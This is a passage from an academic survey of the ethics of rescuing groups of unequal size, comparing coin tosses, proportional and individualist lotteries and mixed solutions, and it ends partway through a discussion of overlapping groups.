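This response works even if the shuffle isn't perfectly even. Let *q* be David's chance of being in the larger of two groups when a conflict arises, and let *p* be that group's chance of winning a lottery, where *p* is less than one. If rescuers always save the larger group, David survives with probability *q*. With the lottery, his chance is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is greater than *q* only if *q* is less than one half. So, considering only his own survival, David should prefer the lottery only if he is more likely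 than not to be in the smaller group. Someone who is alone in three emergencies out of ten still does better when rescuers save the greater number.

But some people's positions will not be random enough. A person who lives in a remote place or has a rare disease may expect to be in the smaller group nearly every time. It would also be hard in practice to decide whose position was random enough, and people would have an incentive to dispute the decision.

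The difficulty is clearest when the same two groups compete repeatedly. In Vong's examples, a charity must choose which of two clans gets scarce medical treatment, and a university has two clubs that want the theatre on the same evenings. If the larger group always wins, the smaller one never gets anything. Vong notes that Scanlon didn't design his procedure for such cases, so they may not be counterexamples to it, but they do show why an initial shuffle can't always serve as a justification. They don't clearly require a lottery, though. If the clubs have sixty and forty members, the university could give them six evenings and four. A lottery matters more when there will be only one evening, or one rescue.

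### Fairness against the good

Broome's criticism of Kamm is more radical, because he denies that the proportional lottery is fair at all. He rejects her arguments for all three procedures she describes, and holds that the only fair procedure is tossing a coin, which she doesn't recommend. But he thinks you should save the five without tossing a coin, because the greater good of saving them overrides fairness.

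This verdict follows from a simple view of fairness. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that when claims are equal, Broome's theory has only one principle, to treat equal claims equally. Taken strictly, the principle would favour saving nobody, since any rescue satisfies some claims and not others that are just as strong. In his 1990 paper *Fairness*, Broome accepted this implication but thought that the good of saving someone outweighs the unfairness. He described an equal chance as a "surrogate" for satisfaction that you can give everyone when you can't give everyone the good itself, so chances of five sixths and one sixth give people with equal claims unequal surrogates.

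A defender of the lottery can reply, as Vong does, that equal claims only need to have an equal influence on the draw. Broome's view has the advantage that it explains why David might feel he is due more than a one-in-six chance. But many people find it hard to believe that letting all six die would be perfectly fair.

His claim that the good of saving more people overrides fairness also needs qualifying. Kamm imagines a doctor and a janitor who equally need a scarce medicine. If the doctor survives, he can save someone else from a different illness, so giving him the medicine would save two people. Kamm thinks the second life saved need not be enough to justify denying the janitor an equal chance.

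In this case, as in the choice between saving Alan and saving both Bob and Christine, one option saves one more life. Kamm can treat the cases differently, because Christine needs the medicine herself, while the doctor's future patient doesn't. It is less clear that Broome can, because he thinks that only the goodness of the outcome favours Bob and Christine, and the outcomes seem equally good in the two cases. If saving one more person overrides fairness in one case, it should apparently do so in the other. Broome could accept this, or say that one extra life isn't enough to override fairness in either case but four extra lives are.

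You could also choose an option between tossing a coin and saving the five outright. If fairness comes in degrees, you might give up some of it for a better expected outcome. *Degrees of Fairness and Proportional Chances* argues that at least one way of measuring how good each degree of fairness is implies that you should hold a proportional lottery.

It is fairly easy to construct a measure that has this implication. Let the groups have *n* and *m* members, and let *p* be the chance you give to the group of *n*. The expected number of survivors is *np* + *m*(1 − *p*). Suppose a coin toss is perfectly fair, and that for each person we subtract the square of the difference between their chance and one half. The total value is then

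*np* + *m*(1 − *p*) − (*n* + *m*)(*p* − 1/2)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives *n* − *m* = 2(*n* + *m*)(*p* − 1/2), so *p* = *n*/(*n* + *m*), the proportional chance. In Taurek's case, the total is 3 for a coin toss, 3.5 for saving the five, and about 3.67 for the proportional lottery. So someone could agree with Broome that the coin toss is fairest and that saving the five does the most good, and still prefer the proportional lottery.

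However, this result depends heavily on how much unfairness counts. If it counts twice as much, the best chance for the five falls from five sixths to two thirds. If it counts half as much, we should save the five without a draw. A compromise between fairness and goodness therefore gives a reason to consider weighted lotteries, but proportional chances are best only for a particular way of weighing the two. The argument from equal shares supports the same chances without our having to decide how much unfairness counts, but it requires that Bob and Christine may pool their shares, which Hirose denies.

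## How does drawing one person differ from weighting the groups?

The proportional lottery gives Bob and Christine a two-thirds chance by adding his third to hers. Timmermann (2004), in *The Individualist Lottery*, reaches the same two thirds without adding anyone's chances. He draws one person, and the groups matter only after that draw.

### One name on the wheel

Alan is on one island, Bob and Christine are on another, and a ship can reach only one island in time. *Save the Five* quotes a passage in which Timmermann's rescuer spins a wheel of fortune with an equal sector for each person. If the wheel lands on Bob's sector, the rescuer sets out to save Bob. The rescuer acquires a duty to save Christine only on reaching the island, because she can then come aboard without anyone losing a place.

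Christine therefore survives if either her own name or Bob's comes up, which gives her the same two-thirds chance as the proportional lottery. (If people belong to more than one group, the winner might have different possible companions, and one spin may not be enough.)

Timmermann's claim that "we neither count, nor aggregate, nor quantify" is true in a limited sense. The rescuer has to put every name on the wheel, so there are as many sectors as people, but needn't know how many people are on each island. A coastguard with only a ship's passenger list could draw a name first and find out afterwards which lifeboat that person had reached. In a proportional lottery, the coastguard would need to know each group's size before setting the chances. As Tank and colleagues note, groups don't feature in Timmermann's procedure itself.

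Timmermann, as quoted by Adams, calls the two lotteries "practically, but not philosophically, equivalent". The philosophical difference matters to someone who agrees with Taurek that two people's losses don't add up to a larger loss. A lottery that weights groups can seem to treat Bob and Christine as a single claimant with a double claim. On Timmermann's account, each person has one ticket, and Christine's extra chance comes from the possibility that Bob's will be drawn. Nobody's claim cancels anyone else's, so the losers can lament their bad luck but can't complain that the rescuer treated them unfairly.

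Timmermann admits that people who don't yet know which island they will be on would be more likely to survive if rescuers always saved the greater number than if they followed his procedure. He thinks members of a society would accept a somewhat lower chance so that nobody discounts their claims at the outset, and he points out that the difference shrinks as the larger group grows. Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, replies that Timmermann gives no argument that accepting the lower chance is rational.

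A numerical example supports Bradley. Suppose that 51 people are about to be divided at random into a group of fifty and a single person. Saving the greater number would give each of them about a 98.0 per cent chance of survival, and the individualist lottery about 96.2 per cent. The lottery adds a 1/2601 chance of being the single person and winning, but removes a 50/2601 chance of being among the fifty and surviving. Someone who cares only about survival should therefore reject the lottery whenever the groups are unequal. People might still accept it because they think it wrong to discount anyone's claim, but then they already share Timmermann's view of fairness.

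Bradley also describes a case in which the wheel is awkward to use. The Joker has three hostages and will divide them at random into a pair and a single person. Before the division, Batman must tick a box to save either the larger group or the smaller one. Drawing a hostage's name wouldn't help, because nobody knows which box would save that hostage. Batman would have to label two sectors "larger group" and one sector "smaller group", which makes the wheel a draw between groups. Using the wheel this way would also give each hostage a 5/9 chance of being saved, down from 2/3 if Batman just ticked the box for the larger group.

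Timmermann could say that Batman needn't spin the wheel at noon. But suppose the Joker divides the hostages, loses the form and asks Batman to fill it in again at one o'clock. On that view, Batman would now have to spin, although Bradley thinks he has learned nothing relevant since noon. This objection is close to Barnett's argument about the die and the two islands.

### Two objections from Hirose

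*Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* criticises proportional chances on two grounds, and the first is that they depend on pooling the chances of people in the same group. Alan, Bob and Christine each start with a baseline chance of one third. Hirose argues that if these chances are fair because they are equal, you can't then add two of them together, because that gives Bob and Christine two thirds each and leaves Alan with one third.

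You could keep everyone's chance at one third by giving Alan a third, Bob and Christine together a third, and saving nobody in the remaining third. But it would be perverse to leave everyone to die when you could save someone. If you divide the remaining third evenly between the two sides, each side has a chance of one half, as in Taurek's coin toss.

Timmermann can answer that he never pools anything. The tickets stay equal, and only the chances of survival differ. This is a fair description of his procedure, but it doesn't fully answer Hirose. Nobody wants a ticket for its own sake, so Hirose can ask why equal tickets should matter more than equal chances of survival.

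Hirose's other objection is that a rescuer who can't save everyone might instead draw the name of someone to leave behind. If Bob's name comes up, the rescuer stays away from his island, and Christine dies with him. Alan dies only if his own name comes up. This inverse lottery gives Alan a two-thirds chance of survival and Bob and Christine a one-third chance. On average it would save 4/3 people, compared with 3/2 for a coin toss and 5/3 for Timmermann's wheel. David would have a five-sixths chance against the five.

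Nobody recommends the reversed lottery. The difficulty is that it also gives each person one equal ticket and lets companions share the fate of the person drawn. Walden makes the same objection to Timmermann's reasoning about what happens once the rescuer reaches the island. He thinks only considerations about numbers can favour a lottery over its reversal. If he is right, Timmermann can't justify his lottery without appealing to numbers, which he hoped to avoid.

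### Drawing losers in two stages

Hirose's objections form a dilemma. If companions may pool their chances, they can apparently pool their chances of losing too, which gives the inverse lottery. If they may not pool, the result is a coin toss. *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* (Huseby 2011) discusses Ben Saunders's reply, which is to draw the people who will *not* be saved, but one at a time and without pooling.

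You could draw two names in six equally likely orders. The table shows whom you would save in each, first if you always make both draws, then if you stop as soon as the people left no longer conflict, and finally if you also rescue any companion you can.

| Names drawn, in order | Always two draws | Stop when the conflict ends | Also rescue the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan, Bob | Christine | Bob and Christine | Bob and Christine |
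| Alan, Christine | Bob | Bob and Christine | Bob and Christine |
| Bob, Alan | Christine | Christine | Bob and Christine |
| Bob, Christine | Alan | Alan | Alan |
| Christine, Alan | Bob | Bob | Bob and Christine |
| Christine, Bob | Alan | Alan | Alan |

If you always make both draws, each person has a 1/3 chance. But once you have drawn Alan's name, there is no reason for another draw, because you can save both of the others. Stopping there gives a 1/3 chance of saving Alan, a 1/3 chance of saving Bob and Christine together, and a 1/6 chance each of saving Bob alone and Christine alone. Bob and Christine now each have a 1/2 chance. Saunders considers this fair, because everyone has received equal consideration and reducing the others' chances would do Alan no good.

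Saving Bob or Christine alone is still wasteful. Suppose you draw names to decide who is left behind, and you draw Bob and then Alan, so you are going to rescue Christine. You drew Bob's name only because you couldn't save everyone, and you can now save him without making Alan worse off. Leaving him on the island out of respect for the draw would be absurd. If you always save Bob and Christine together, each has a two-thirds chance, and Alan still has one third.

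The method gives any two separate groups chances proportional to their sizes. If you kept drawing until one name was left, that person would always belong to the group you rescue, and everyone is equally likely to be last. So Saunders's procedure is Timmermann's lottery with the last name drawn deciding the rescue instead of the first. Walden lists a draw of this kind, in which the last ping-pong ball out of the bag wins, among the ordinary ways of holding a lottery.

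This seems to rule out the inverse lottery. Drawing Bob's name doesn't settle whether to save Alan or Christine. Under the inverse lottery, you immediately save Alan, and Christine dies although her name was never drawn and you could still have saved her. Rescuing a companion under Timmermann's lottery is different because it benefits the companion and harms nobody. This gives us a reason to prefer Timmermann's lottery to the inverse lottery without comparing group sizes, so Walden's claim that only numbers could decide between them looks too strong.

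Saunders's reply is less successful against the coin toss. After he stops the unnecessary draws, Alan has a one-third chance, while Bob and Christine each have one half. A coin toss would give all three one half, which is better for Alan and no worse for Bob or Christine. Alan can therefore object to the procedure at that stage, even if reducing the others' chances wouldn't help him. Rescuing the companion raises Bob's and Christine's chances above one half, but Alan's chance remains a sixth lower than it would be with the coin. This is a loss to him unless he was due only one third in the first place.

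Saunders shows how to reach proportional chances without pooling and without having to accept the inverse lottery, but he doesn't show that people with equal claims should start with equal tickets rather than equal chances of survival. Anyone who agrees with Hirose or Broome on that point can still insist on a coin toss.

### Would a coin do as well?

Huseby argues that non-consequentialists, who deny that only the goodness of outcomes determines what we should do, ought to toss a coin rather than spin a wheel if they must do one or the other. He thinks they have reason to save the larger group outright in most situations, and he is asking about the rest. He grants that lotteries will appeal more than a coin toss because they usually save the larger group. But he sets this reason aside because it appeals to outcomes, and he wants to judge Timmermann's and Saunders's arguments only on their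 non-consequentialist aspects.

Without that appeal, it is harder to see why the wheel is better than the coin. Huseby considers the coin toss no less fair. The duty to rescue the winner's companions doesn't favor the wheel, because a rescuer who tosses a coin and sails to Bob's island will have to save Christine too. The wheel's remaining advantage seems to be that each person gets a separate chance. But if there were two people on each island, the wheel and the coin would both give everyone a one-half chance, yet on this view it would still be in some sense wrong to use the coin. Huseby finds this "overly formalistic".

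He thinks the "marginal difference criterion" is a better defence of the wheel. It requires that each additional person make a difference to the rescuer's procedure. Kamm and Scanlon appeal to this requirement when they complain on Christine's behalf. Huseby accepts that the individualist lottery arguably satisfies the criterion better than its rivals do. But he rejects the criterion, and he believes his argument would succeed even if the criterion were sound.

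That last claim seems doubtful. Someone who refuses to add up losses can still think that Christine's arrival should affect the draw. She is asking for a ticket, and the rescuer can give her one without treating her death and Bob's as a single larger loss. Refusing to aggregate is compatible with either procedure, but a non-consequentialist who also accepts the criterion has a reason to spin the wheel. Huseby's argument works better against someone who, like Timmermann, hopes to derive the wheel from equal respect without relying on the criterion.

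### People you notice late

Adams denies that the two lotteries are equivalent even in practice. Suppose you toss a coin to decide which of two people to rescue, and then notice that each has a companion. The coin gave each side a one-half chance, which is still the right proportion for two against two. A rescuer who cares only about proportions can therefore act on the toss, but Timmermann's rescuer has to draw again because the companions were not included in the first draw.

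In Adams's main example, John sees two rocks in the sea, with one person on the left rock and two on the right. He holds a proportional lottery, which gives the left rock a one-third chance, and the left rock wins. As he swims towards it, he notices a third person on the right rock. He holds a new lottery with odds of one to three, and the right rock wins. He turns round and then notices one more person on each rock, making two on the left and four on the right.

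These numbers are in the same proportion as the original one and two. Adams thinks the most plausible version of the proportional lottery is "conservative", meaning that John should respect an earlier draw if it turns out to have given the groups the right chances. John must therefore swim back to the left rock. But a moment ago he had to save the people on the right, and since then he has noticed only one more person on each side.

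Adams believes this violates his Anti-Transformation Requirement, which says that if you have most reason to save one group, adding one person of equal moral importance to each group can't immediately give you most reason to save the other. At most, you may have to draw again. Adams argues that a direct switch would make sense only if the person added to the other group had a stronger claim. His requirement is weaker than Kamm and Scanlon's view that the two new claims balance, which would leave you obliged to save the same group as before.

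A defender of the conservative rule could reply that John's duty changes because the left rock won an earlier draw, not because the newcomer there has a stronger claim. But three of the six people were not in that draw, and it is hard to see why its result should bind John merely because the proportions are the same.

Adams thinks that someone who favours weighting the groups is committed to the conservative rule. If it matters exactly how many people there are, and not just what proportion are in each group, he sees no reason not to always use the individualist lottery. This overlooks the rationale for pooling, which is that a group's chance should be the sum of its members' equal shares. On that view, a draw that gave half the people no share reached the right total by accident, so a defender of the proportional lottery has a reason to draw again.

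Drawing again wouldn't make the chances any less proportional either. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, points out that a lottery gives you a particular chance only if people afterwards treat its outcome as binding. To find the left rock's chance, we therefore need to know the rule John follows as well as the odds in each draw. Under the conservative rule, the original draw settles the matter and the left rock has a one-third chance. If John holds a new lottery among all six people, its chance is two sixths, which is the same. (This assumes that what John notices doesn't depend on which way he is swimming.)

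One drawback of a completely new draw is that it ignores any earlier win. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (Le Blevennec, 2023) discusses a case of Vong's in which sailors A and B fall overboard and there is only one buoy. B wins a draw for it, but C and D fall in before anyone throws it. Vong would hold a new draw that gives each of the four a one-quarter chance. Broome objected that B's victory would then count for nothing. If more sailors kept falling in, B could win every draw except the last and drown.

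Broome suggested leaving A out of the new draw, giving B a one-half chance, and giving C and D one quarter each. B had only a one-half chance of winning the earlier draw, so all four sailors have a one-quarter chance overall. Le Blevennec favours a weighted procedure of this kind.

John could do something similar. When he notices a fourth person, he gives that person a 1/4 chance of becoming the winner and leaves the current winner with 3/4. If the newcomer wins, John saves everyone on the right rock. When he notices two more people, one on each rock, he gives each of them a 1/6 chance and leaves 4/6 with the current winner, who in Adams's story is on the right rock. The right rock therefore has a 5/6 chance in the final draw (4/6 plus its newcomer's 1/6), and the left rock has 1/6.

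Before any of the draws, the left rock's overall chance under this rule is

1/4 × 5/6 + 3/4 × 1/6 = 8/24 = 1/3,

where 1/4 is the chance that it is ahead when John notices the last two people. The chances are proportional, earlier victories count for something, and John never has to turn back without a draw. Adams's example is therefore a good objection to the conservative rule, but it doesn't refute the proportional lottery. The defender who adopts this solution does, however, give each newcomer an individual share of the draw, which is much closer to Timmermann's reasoning than to comparing the sizes of the groups.

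## Is giving the few a chance worth the risk of losing the many?

A proportional lottery sometimes picks the smaller group, and then more people die than had to. The average number of extra deaths depends on the sizes of the two groups. It is surprisingly low when one group has a million people and the other has one, and higher in some cases where the groups are less unequal.

### The cost in lives

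With *n* people in the larger group and *m* in the smaller, the proportional lottery saves on average *m*(*n* − *m*)/(*n* + *m*) fewer lives than always saving the larger group. This difference is always less than *m*. The table gives it for several pairs of groups.

| Groups | Save the greater number | Proportional lottery | Cost of the lottery | Cost of a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 1 | 5 | 4.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
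| 1,001 against 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,000.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 against 400 | 1,000 | 828.6 | 171.4 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 against 1 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 | just under 1 | 499,999.5 |

A weighted lottery that gives David a chance against a million others would save him instead of them only once in 1,000,001 draws. On average, it would lose less than one life more than saving the million outright, so it is less reckless than it sounds. The charge of recklessness is far stronger against Taurek's coin toss, which would lose nearly half a million more lives on average.

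One life is still a lot to lose for so small a chance. If you save the million outright, only David dies. The lottery gives him about a one-in-a-million chance of survival, but it raises the expected number of deaths to 2*nm*/(*n* + *m*), which here is almost two. This average may also understate the harm if you think that losing a million people at once is worse than a million separate deaths.

The limit is also less reassuring when the smaller group is large. If the larger group has 1,000 members, the average loss is greatest, at about 172 lives, when the smaller group has about 414. Critics of the lottery might make a stronger case with the example of 1,000 against 400 than with a million against one.

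Someone who refuses to add up losses will see all these cases differently. Compared with saving the larger group outright, the lottery lowers the chance of each person in the larger group by *m*/(*n* + *m*) and raises the chance of each person in the smaller group by the same amount. Nobody loses more than David gains, so the objection that the lottery risks too much depends on how many people lose.

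### Is a small chance worth having?

Hirose criticises weighted lotteries in general, including proportional ones. In *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases*, he claims that we should distribute the good of rescue, not the chance of it. He gives the example of two loaves and two hungry people, where each person should get a loaf rather than both loaves going to the winner of a coin toss.

Saunders (2009) presents the raffle that guarantees each person a loaf in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases*, and replies that it is artificial to judge a procedure apart from its likely results. If there were only one loaf and it had to go whole to one person, the raffle would end after one draw, and the loser would have had only a chance. So the example doesn't show that chances are worthless when an equal division is impossible.

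Taurek's drug is an awkward case because it can be divided among the five but not shared between them and David. Hirose could say that rescuing five people spreads the good more widely than rescuing one. But the loaves example doesn't show whether an even split is better because it is equal or because it feeds more people. If it is better because it feeds more people, the same reason applies to rescuing the five, but then the example relies on the assumption that numbers count.

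Hirose also claims that giving David a chance isn't the only way to respect him, which seems right. A court can respect both sides by hearing them properly, without giving the weaker case a small chance of winning. Similarly, a rescuer could take full account of David's life and still save the five. A defender of lotteries can answer that David, unlike the losing side in court, has a claim as strong as anyone else's. Even if respect doesn't require giving him a chance, the rescuer's duty to David in particular may be a reason to do something for him.

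He also complains that a weighted lottery is deceptive, because it shows the single stranger negligible respect. David would probably take little comfort from a one-in-a-million chance. A defender could compare the lottery to a raffle in which a million and one people compete for one place. Everyone's chance would be tiny, but only because so many people wanted the place, and nobody would accuse the organisers of merely pretending to include them. However, everyone in that raffle has equally poor odds, while in David's case the others are almost certain to live. The comparison helps only if equal tickets matter more than equal chances of survival, which Hirose denies.

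Even on the defender's view, being included in the lottery benefits David less as the other group grows, while the expected number of extra lives lost by including him rises towards one. That may be a reason to hold lotteries only when the groups are reasonably close in size.

### Must you hold a lottery at all?

Even when there is one person on each side, it isn't obvious that you must hold a lottery. Henning thinks you may simply pick someone, and he rejects three grounds for a duty to hold a lottery.

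One reason to give the few a chance is surrogate satisfaction, Broome's idea that a chance of rescue partly stands in for rescue. Henning asks you to imagine being one of two people in danger. The rescuer will either toss a fair coin or save the person whose name she wrote on a piece of paper earlier. You have no idea whose name it is, so you seem equally likely to survive either way and have no selfish reason to pay for the coin toss. If the coin's chance were an extra benefit, you might want the toss even if you thought your own name was slightly more likely to be on the paper. Henning says that treating the chance as an extra benefit counts it twice, once as a prospect of survival and again as a good in itself.

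The best reply is probably to give up the claim that a chance is a benefit. Suppose a judge has taken a bribe, but you don't know from which side. You may be as likely to win as in a fair trial, yet you would still have a complaint about how you were treated. But this reply abandons surrogate satisfaction and appeals to the fairness of the procedure.

Henning's second target is procedural fairness. Its defenders usually say that a lottery keeps out bad reasons, such as racism. He answers that other methods do so too. You could choose a random date and save whoever has the next birthday. If one birthday falls a week before the other, the person with the earlier one has about a 98 per cent chance, but prejudice plays no part. He also points out that a prejudiced rescuer may misjudge whether two people have equal claims, and tossing a coin can't correct that mistake.

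Removing bias from one stage of a decision still seems worthwhile, even if some remains in another. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, gives suspected bias as a reason to prefer an artificial lottery to a "natural" one. A doctor's judgment that two patients are equally ill is also easier to check than a choice made on a whim, because she can explain her reasons. Henning prefers quotas for institutions that make many such choices. A run of coin tosses might save mostly men, and alternating between men and women would prevent this. But a quota corrects only the imbalances that someone has thought to measure.

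These replies support a draw where bias is a real danger, but not a *weighted* draw between David and the five. Saving the greater number keeps prejudice out just as well, since anyone can check the count.

The third argument Henning criticizes appeals to ideal consent. If you and I agree to toss a coin for a car we share, the loser gives up his claim to it, and perhaps people in danger ought to accept a lottery in the same way. Henning replies that any moral reason to consent would probably come from a moral reason to hold the lottery, which is what the argument was meant to provide. A frightened person might accept even odds to avoid worse ones, but if giving them worse odds would wrong them, they consent under duress.

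A contractualist can avoid relying on consent. On Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Can contractualism really avoid aggregation?* argues that someone could reasonably reject the coin toss and someone else could reasonably reject saving the majority, so contractualists should adopt a weighted lottery.

People could object to the weighted lottery too. We could compare these objections by measuring how far each person's chance falls short of the best chance they would get under any of the three procedures. With five against one, the largest shortfall is 1/2 if you save the five, 1/2 if you toss a coin, and 1/3 under the proportional lottery, where it falls on David. The proportional lottery does best of the three by this measure, but a lottery weighted three to one would do better still, with a shortfall of 1/4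 for everyone. The same method would also give odds of three to one when a million people stand against David, and almost nobody would accept that. So comparing objections in this way may support weighting the lottery, but not in proportion to the size of each group.

Henning's scepticism is also awkward for Taurek's followers, because it leaves them with the simple Taurekian view that you may save David just because you feel like it. Defenders of weighted lotteries also argue that Christine must make a difference when she joins Bob. They could let you choose between Alan and Bob and require a draw only after she arrives. But it would be a little strange if you could choose freely when the two sides were equal and had to draw lots once there was more reason to save one of them.

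### The case against drawing lots for medicine

In *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, Fumagalli (2021) opposes most lotteries for intensive care beds, organs and vaccines. He thinks doctors should typically give these resources directly to the patients with the strongest claims. He considers six arguments for lotteries, based on convenience, tie-breaking, equal chances, fairness, incommensurability and unjust discrimination.

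Several of Fumagalli's replies depend on how much doctors can know. Two patients rarely have exactly equal claims, so a lottery that only broke ties would rarely be used. Doctors can often tell whose need is greater, which is enough to choose directly, even if they don't know by how much. A weighted lottery requires them to know how much the claims differ, so it may take more time than it saves. Fumagalli also doubts that it helps to call claims incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale, because whoever sets the weights will need such a scale.

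A defender's best answer is to let doctors rule out patients on clear medical grounds and then hold an equal draw among the rest, which needs no fine measurements. Fumagalli objects that nobody has said how much screening is enough, and that doctors could choose among the remaining patients themselves instead of holding a draw. The objection about screening is reasonable, but doctors who choose directly face a similar problem, because they must decide when a small difference between patients is reliable enough to settle who lives.

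Fumagalli largely follows Henning on equal chances. He also says a rule can disadvantage some patients without unjustly discriminating against them, as when doctors favour young patients because they are more likely to benefit. Hospitals can also hide patients' race and wealth from the people who decide. A defender of lotteries can welcome these precautions and still want a lottery when several patients remain tied.

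If the strengths of two claims correspond to chances of 99 and 1 per cent, the weaker claimant loses almost nothing when the medicine goes directly to the stronger one. But if the chances are 51 and 49 per cent, the weaker claimant loses nearly an even chance because of a tiny difference in strength. Fumagalli replies that this assumes the weaker claimant was due a 49 per cent chance to begin with. He adds that defenders of lotteries don't say when a difference becomes small enough to justify a draw.

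It is fair to ask for a cut-off from people who want lotteries only when claims are close. Someone who always uses weighted lotteries doesn't need one, because the weaker claimant's chance shrinks as the difference between the claims grows. Direct allocation has the sharpest cut-off. If two claims are equal, any reliable improvement in one reduces the other person's chance from whatever the tie-break gave them to zero.

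Fumagalli's argument also helps little with the case of David and the five. All six people have equally strong claims, so a rule of giving the drug to whoever has the strongest claim doesn't settle who should get it. To conclude that you should save the five, you would need a further argument for combining their claims.

### Lotteries only when the numbers are close

A mixed solution typically calls for a coin toss when two groups are close in size and for saving the larger group when they are not. Lawlor similarly thinks that numbers and equal chances both matter but that neither is always decisive. A mixed solution needs a rule for how close in size the groups must be to warrant a coin toss. Van Gils (2019) compares several attempts at such a rule in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* and adds his own.

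Hirose suggests one in later work. Suppose that saving the larger group outright does an amount of unfairness *u*, measured in lives, to each person left behind. The value of saving that group is then *n* − *mu*. A coin toss involves no such unfairness and is worth (*n* + *m*)/2. Tossing the coin is better if

*n* − *mu* < (*n* + *m*)/2, or equivalently *n*/*m* < 1 + 2*u*.

If *u* is a tenth of a life, you should toss a coin whenever the larger group is less than 20 per cent larger. You would toss a coin between groups of 1,001 and 1,000, but save the five rather than David.

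The philosopher Martin Peterson objected that unfairness doesn't add up across people in this way. Whether the groups are 2 and 1 or 2,000 and 1,000, there are two survivors for each person left behind, so he saw no reason to think the larger case involves more unfairness. On Hirose's formula, the larger case involves a thousand times more unfairness, but it also has a thousand times more lives at stake, so the verdict is the same in both cases. Peterson may be right about unfairness, but this example doesn't show that Hirose's rule gives the wrong answer.

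Hirose's cut-off is not entirely arbitrary, since it falls where the two options are equally good. But its position depends on the value of *u*, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that value. People's chances also change sharply at the cut-off. If *u* is a tenth, you toss a coin between groups of 1,199 and 1,000. If the larger group has 1,201 members, you save it, so two extra people reduce the chances of the other thousand from one half to zero.

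Jan Gertken counts reasons instead. Each person in the smaller group gives you one reason to save them and another not to treat them unfairly by denying them an equal chance. With groups of 1,000 and 1,001, there are 2,000 reasons against going straight to the larger group and 1,001 in favour. With groups of one and 1,000, there are two against and 1,000 in favour. If all the reasons have the same weight, they favour a coin toss until the larger group is twice the size of the smaller. That is a large loss to accept for equal chances, because a coin toss between groups of 1,999 and 1,000 would save about 500 fewer people on average than going straight to the larger group.

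Peterson's own proposal has no cut-off. He thinks that fairness and the number of lives saved are incommensurable, so neither simply outweighs the other. As van Gils describes it, his "weighted force rule" assigns a force *F*₁ to the duty to toss a coin and *F*₂ to the duty to save the greater number. You toss the coin with probability *F*₁/(*F*₁ + *F*₂), and otherwise you save the larger group. Van Gils objects that adding the forces seems to require the common scale Peterson rejects, and that Peterson lets you ignore the result.

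This lottery about whether to hold a lottery can give each group the same chance as the proportional lottery. Suppose you save the five outright with probability 2/3 and otherwise toss a coin between them and the one. Their overall chance is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, which is their proportional chance. In general, if the larger group has *n* people and the smaller has *m*, you get proportional chances by saving the larger group outright with probability (*n* − *m*)/(*n* + *m*) and tossing a coin the rest of the time. The proportional lottery is therefore itself a mixed solution, in which the coin toss becomes less likely as the larger group's share of the total grows.

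Van Gils would simply save the larger group, even with 1,001 people against 1,000. He counts a fairness violation for every pair in which one person lives and the other, with an equal claim, dies. Saving *n* people and leaving *m* creates *nm* such pairs, and so does saving the *m* instead. Fairness therefore favours neither outcome, and he lets the extra life decide. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but mainly because it stops using lotteries for unequal groups. His count also compares only the two outcomes, so it can't measure whether a coin toss treats people more fairly *before* anyone dies, which was the case for tossing one.

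A better mixed solution might use the proportional lottery unless the numbers are extremely unequal, and then save the larger group. Suppose the cut-off is 99 against one. David would lose a 1 per cent chance, and the rescuer would save almost one more life on average. The number 99 would still be arbitrary, but it would matter much less than a cut-off for coin tosses, because moving it to 150 or 200 would hardly change anyone's chances. This would deal with the case of a million against one, but not with 1,000 against 400, where the smaller group has a 29 per cent chance and the lottery saves about 171 fewer lives on average. Anyone who supports a proportional lottery has to accept a loss of that size.

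## How should chances be set when people belong to several groups?

The calculations so far assume that you can save each person in only one way. When someone belongs to several groups, it isn't obvious which group their share of the draw should support. Vong (2020) argues in *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries* that these overlap cases force anyone who believes in lotteries to adopt a weighted one. Overlap also occurs outside rescues, since a policy can be acceptable to several factions.

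Hausman discusses an example of Vong's in which six people, A to F, have equal claims to a good, and you can give it only to one of four pairs: A and B, A and C, D and E, or D and F. You can't give all six the same chance unless that chance is zero. B benefits only if A and B are chosen, and C only if A and C are chosen, so A's chance is always the sum of B's and C's. If all three had the same chance *c*, then *c* = 2*c*, so *c* must be zero.

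If each pair gets a chance of 1/4, A and D each have a chance of 1/2, while B, C, E and F each have 1/4. Vong suggests that this is fair. Hausman adds that it makes the smallest chance as large as possible. Whichever pair wins, exactly one of B, C, E and F benefits, so their chances add up to one, and they can't all have more than 1/4.

This lottery is weighted in that A's chance is twice B's. But every pair has two members, so the example gives no reason to favour *larger* groups. A follower of Taurek could give the four pairs equal chances and still toss a coin between David and the five. The example is harder to reconcile with Broome's view that equal claims call for equal chances. He would have to settle for chances that are as equal as possible, or give nobody anything.

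### Four ways to divide a share

Any procedure that ignores people's names must give Vong's four pairs equal chances, so we need a less symmetrical example to tell the procedures apart. In Hausman's example, Ann, Bill, Chuck and Diane have equal claims, and you can save only one of the groups AB, ABC, CD and BC. Each person's baseline chance is 1/4.

Two of these groups, AB and BC, are parts of ABC. If either wins the lottery, you should save all of ABC, because leaving the third person behind would help nobody. The choice is therefore between ABC and CD, and Chuck survives either way.

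*The rescaled proportional lottery.* AB, BC and CD each contain 2/4 of the claimants, and ABC contains 3/4. These fractions add up to 9/4 because most of the people belong to several groups. Hausman adapts Kamm's procedure by dividing each fraction by the total, which gives ABC a chance of 3/9 and each of the others 2/9. When the chances of AB and BC are passed on to ABC, it has 7/9 and CD has 2/9.

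Vong describes but rejects the *equal composition-sensitive lottery*, in which each person divides their baseline chance equally among their groups. Ann gives 1/8 to each of her two groups, Bill and Chuck give 1/12 to each of their three, and Diane gives her whole 1/4 to CD. The totals are 5/24 for AB, 7/24 for ABC, 4/24 for BC and 8/24 for CD. ABC includes everyone in AB and BC, so it also receives their chances and ends up with 2/3, while CD has 1/3.

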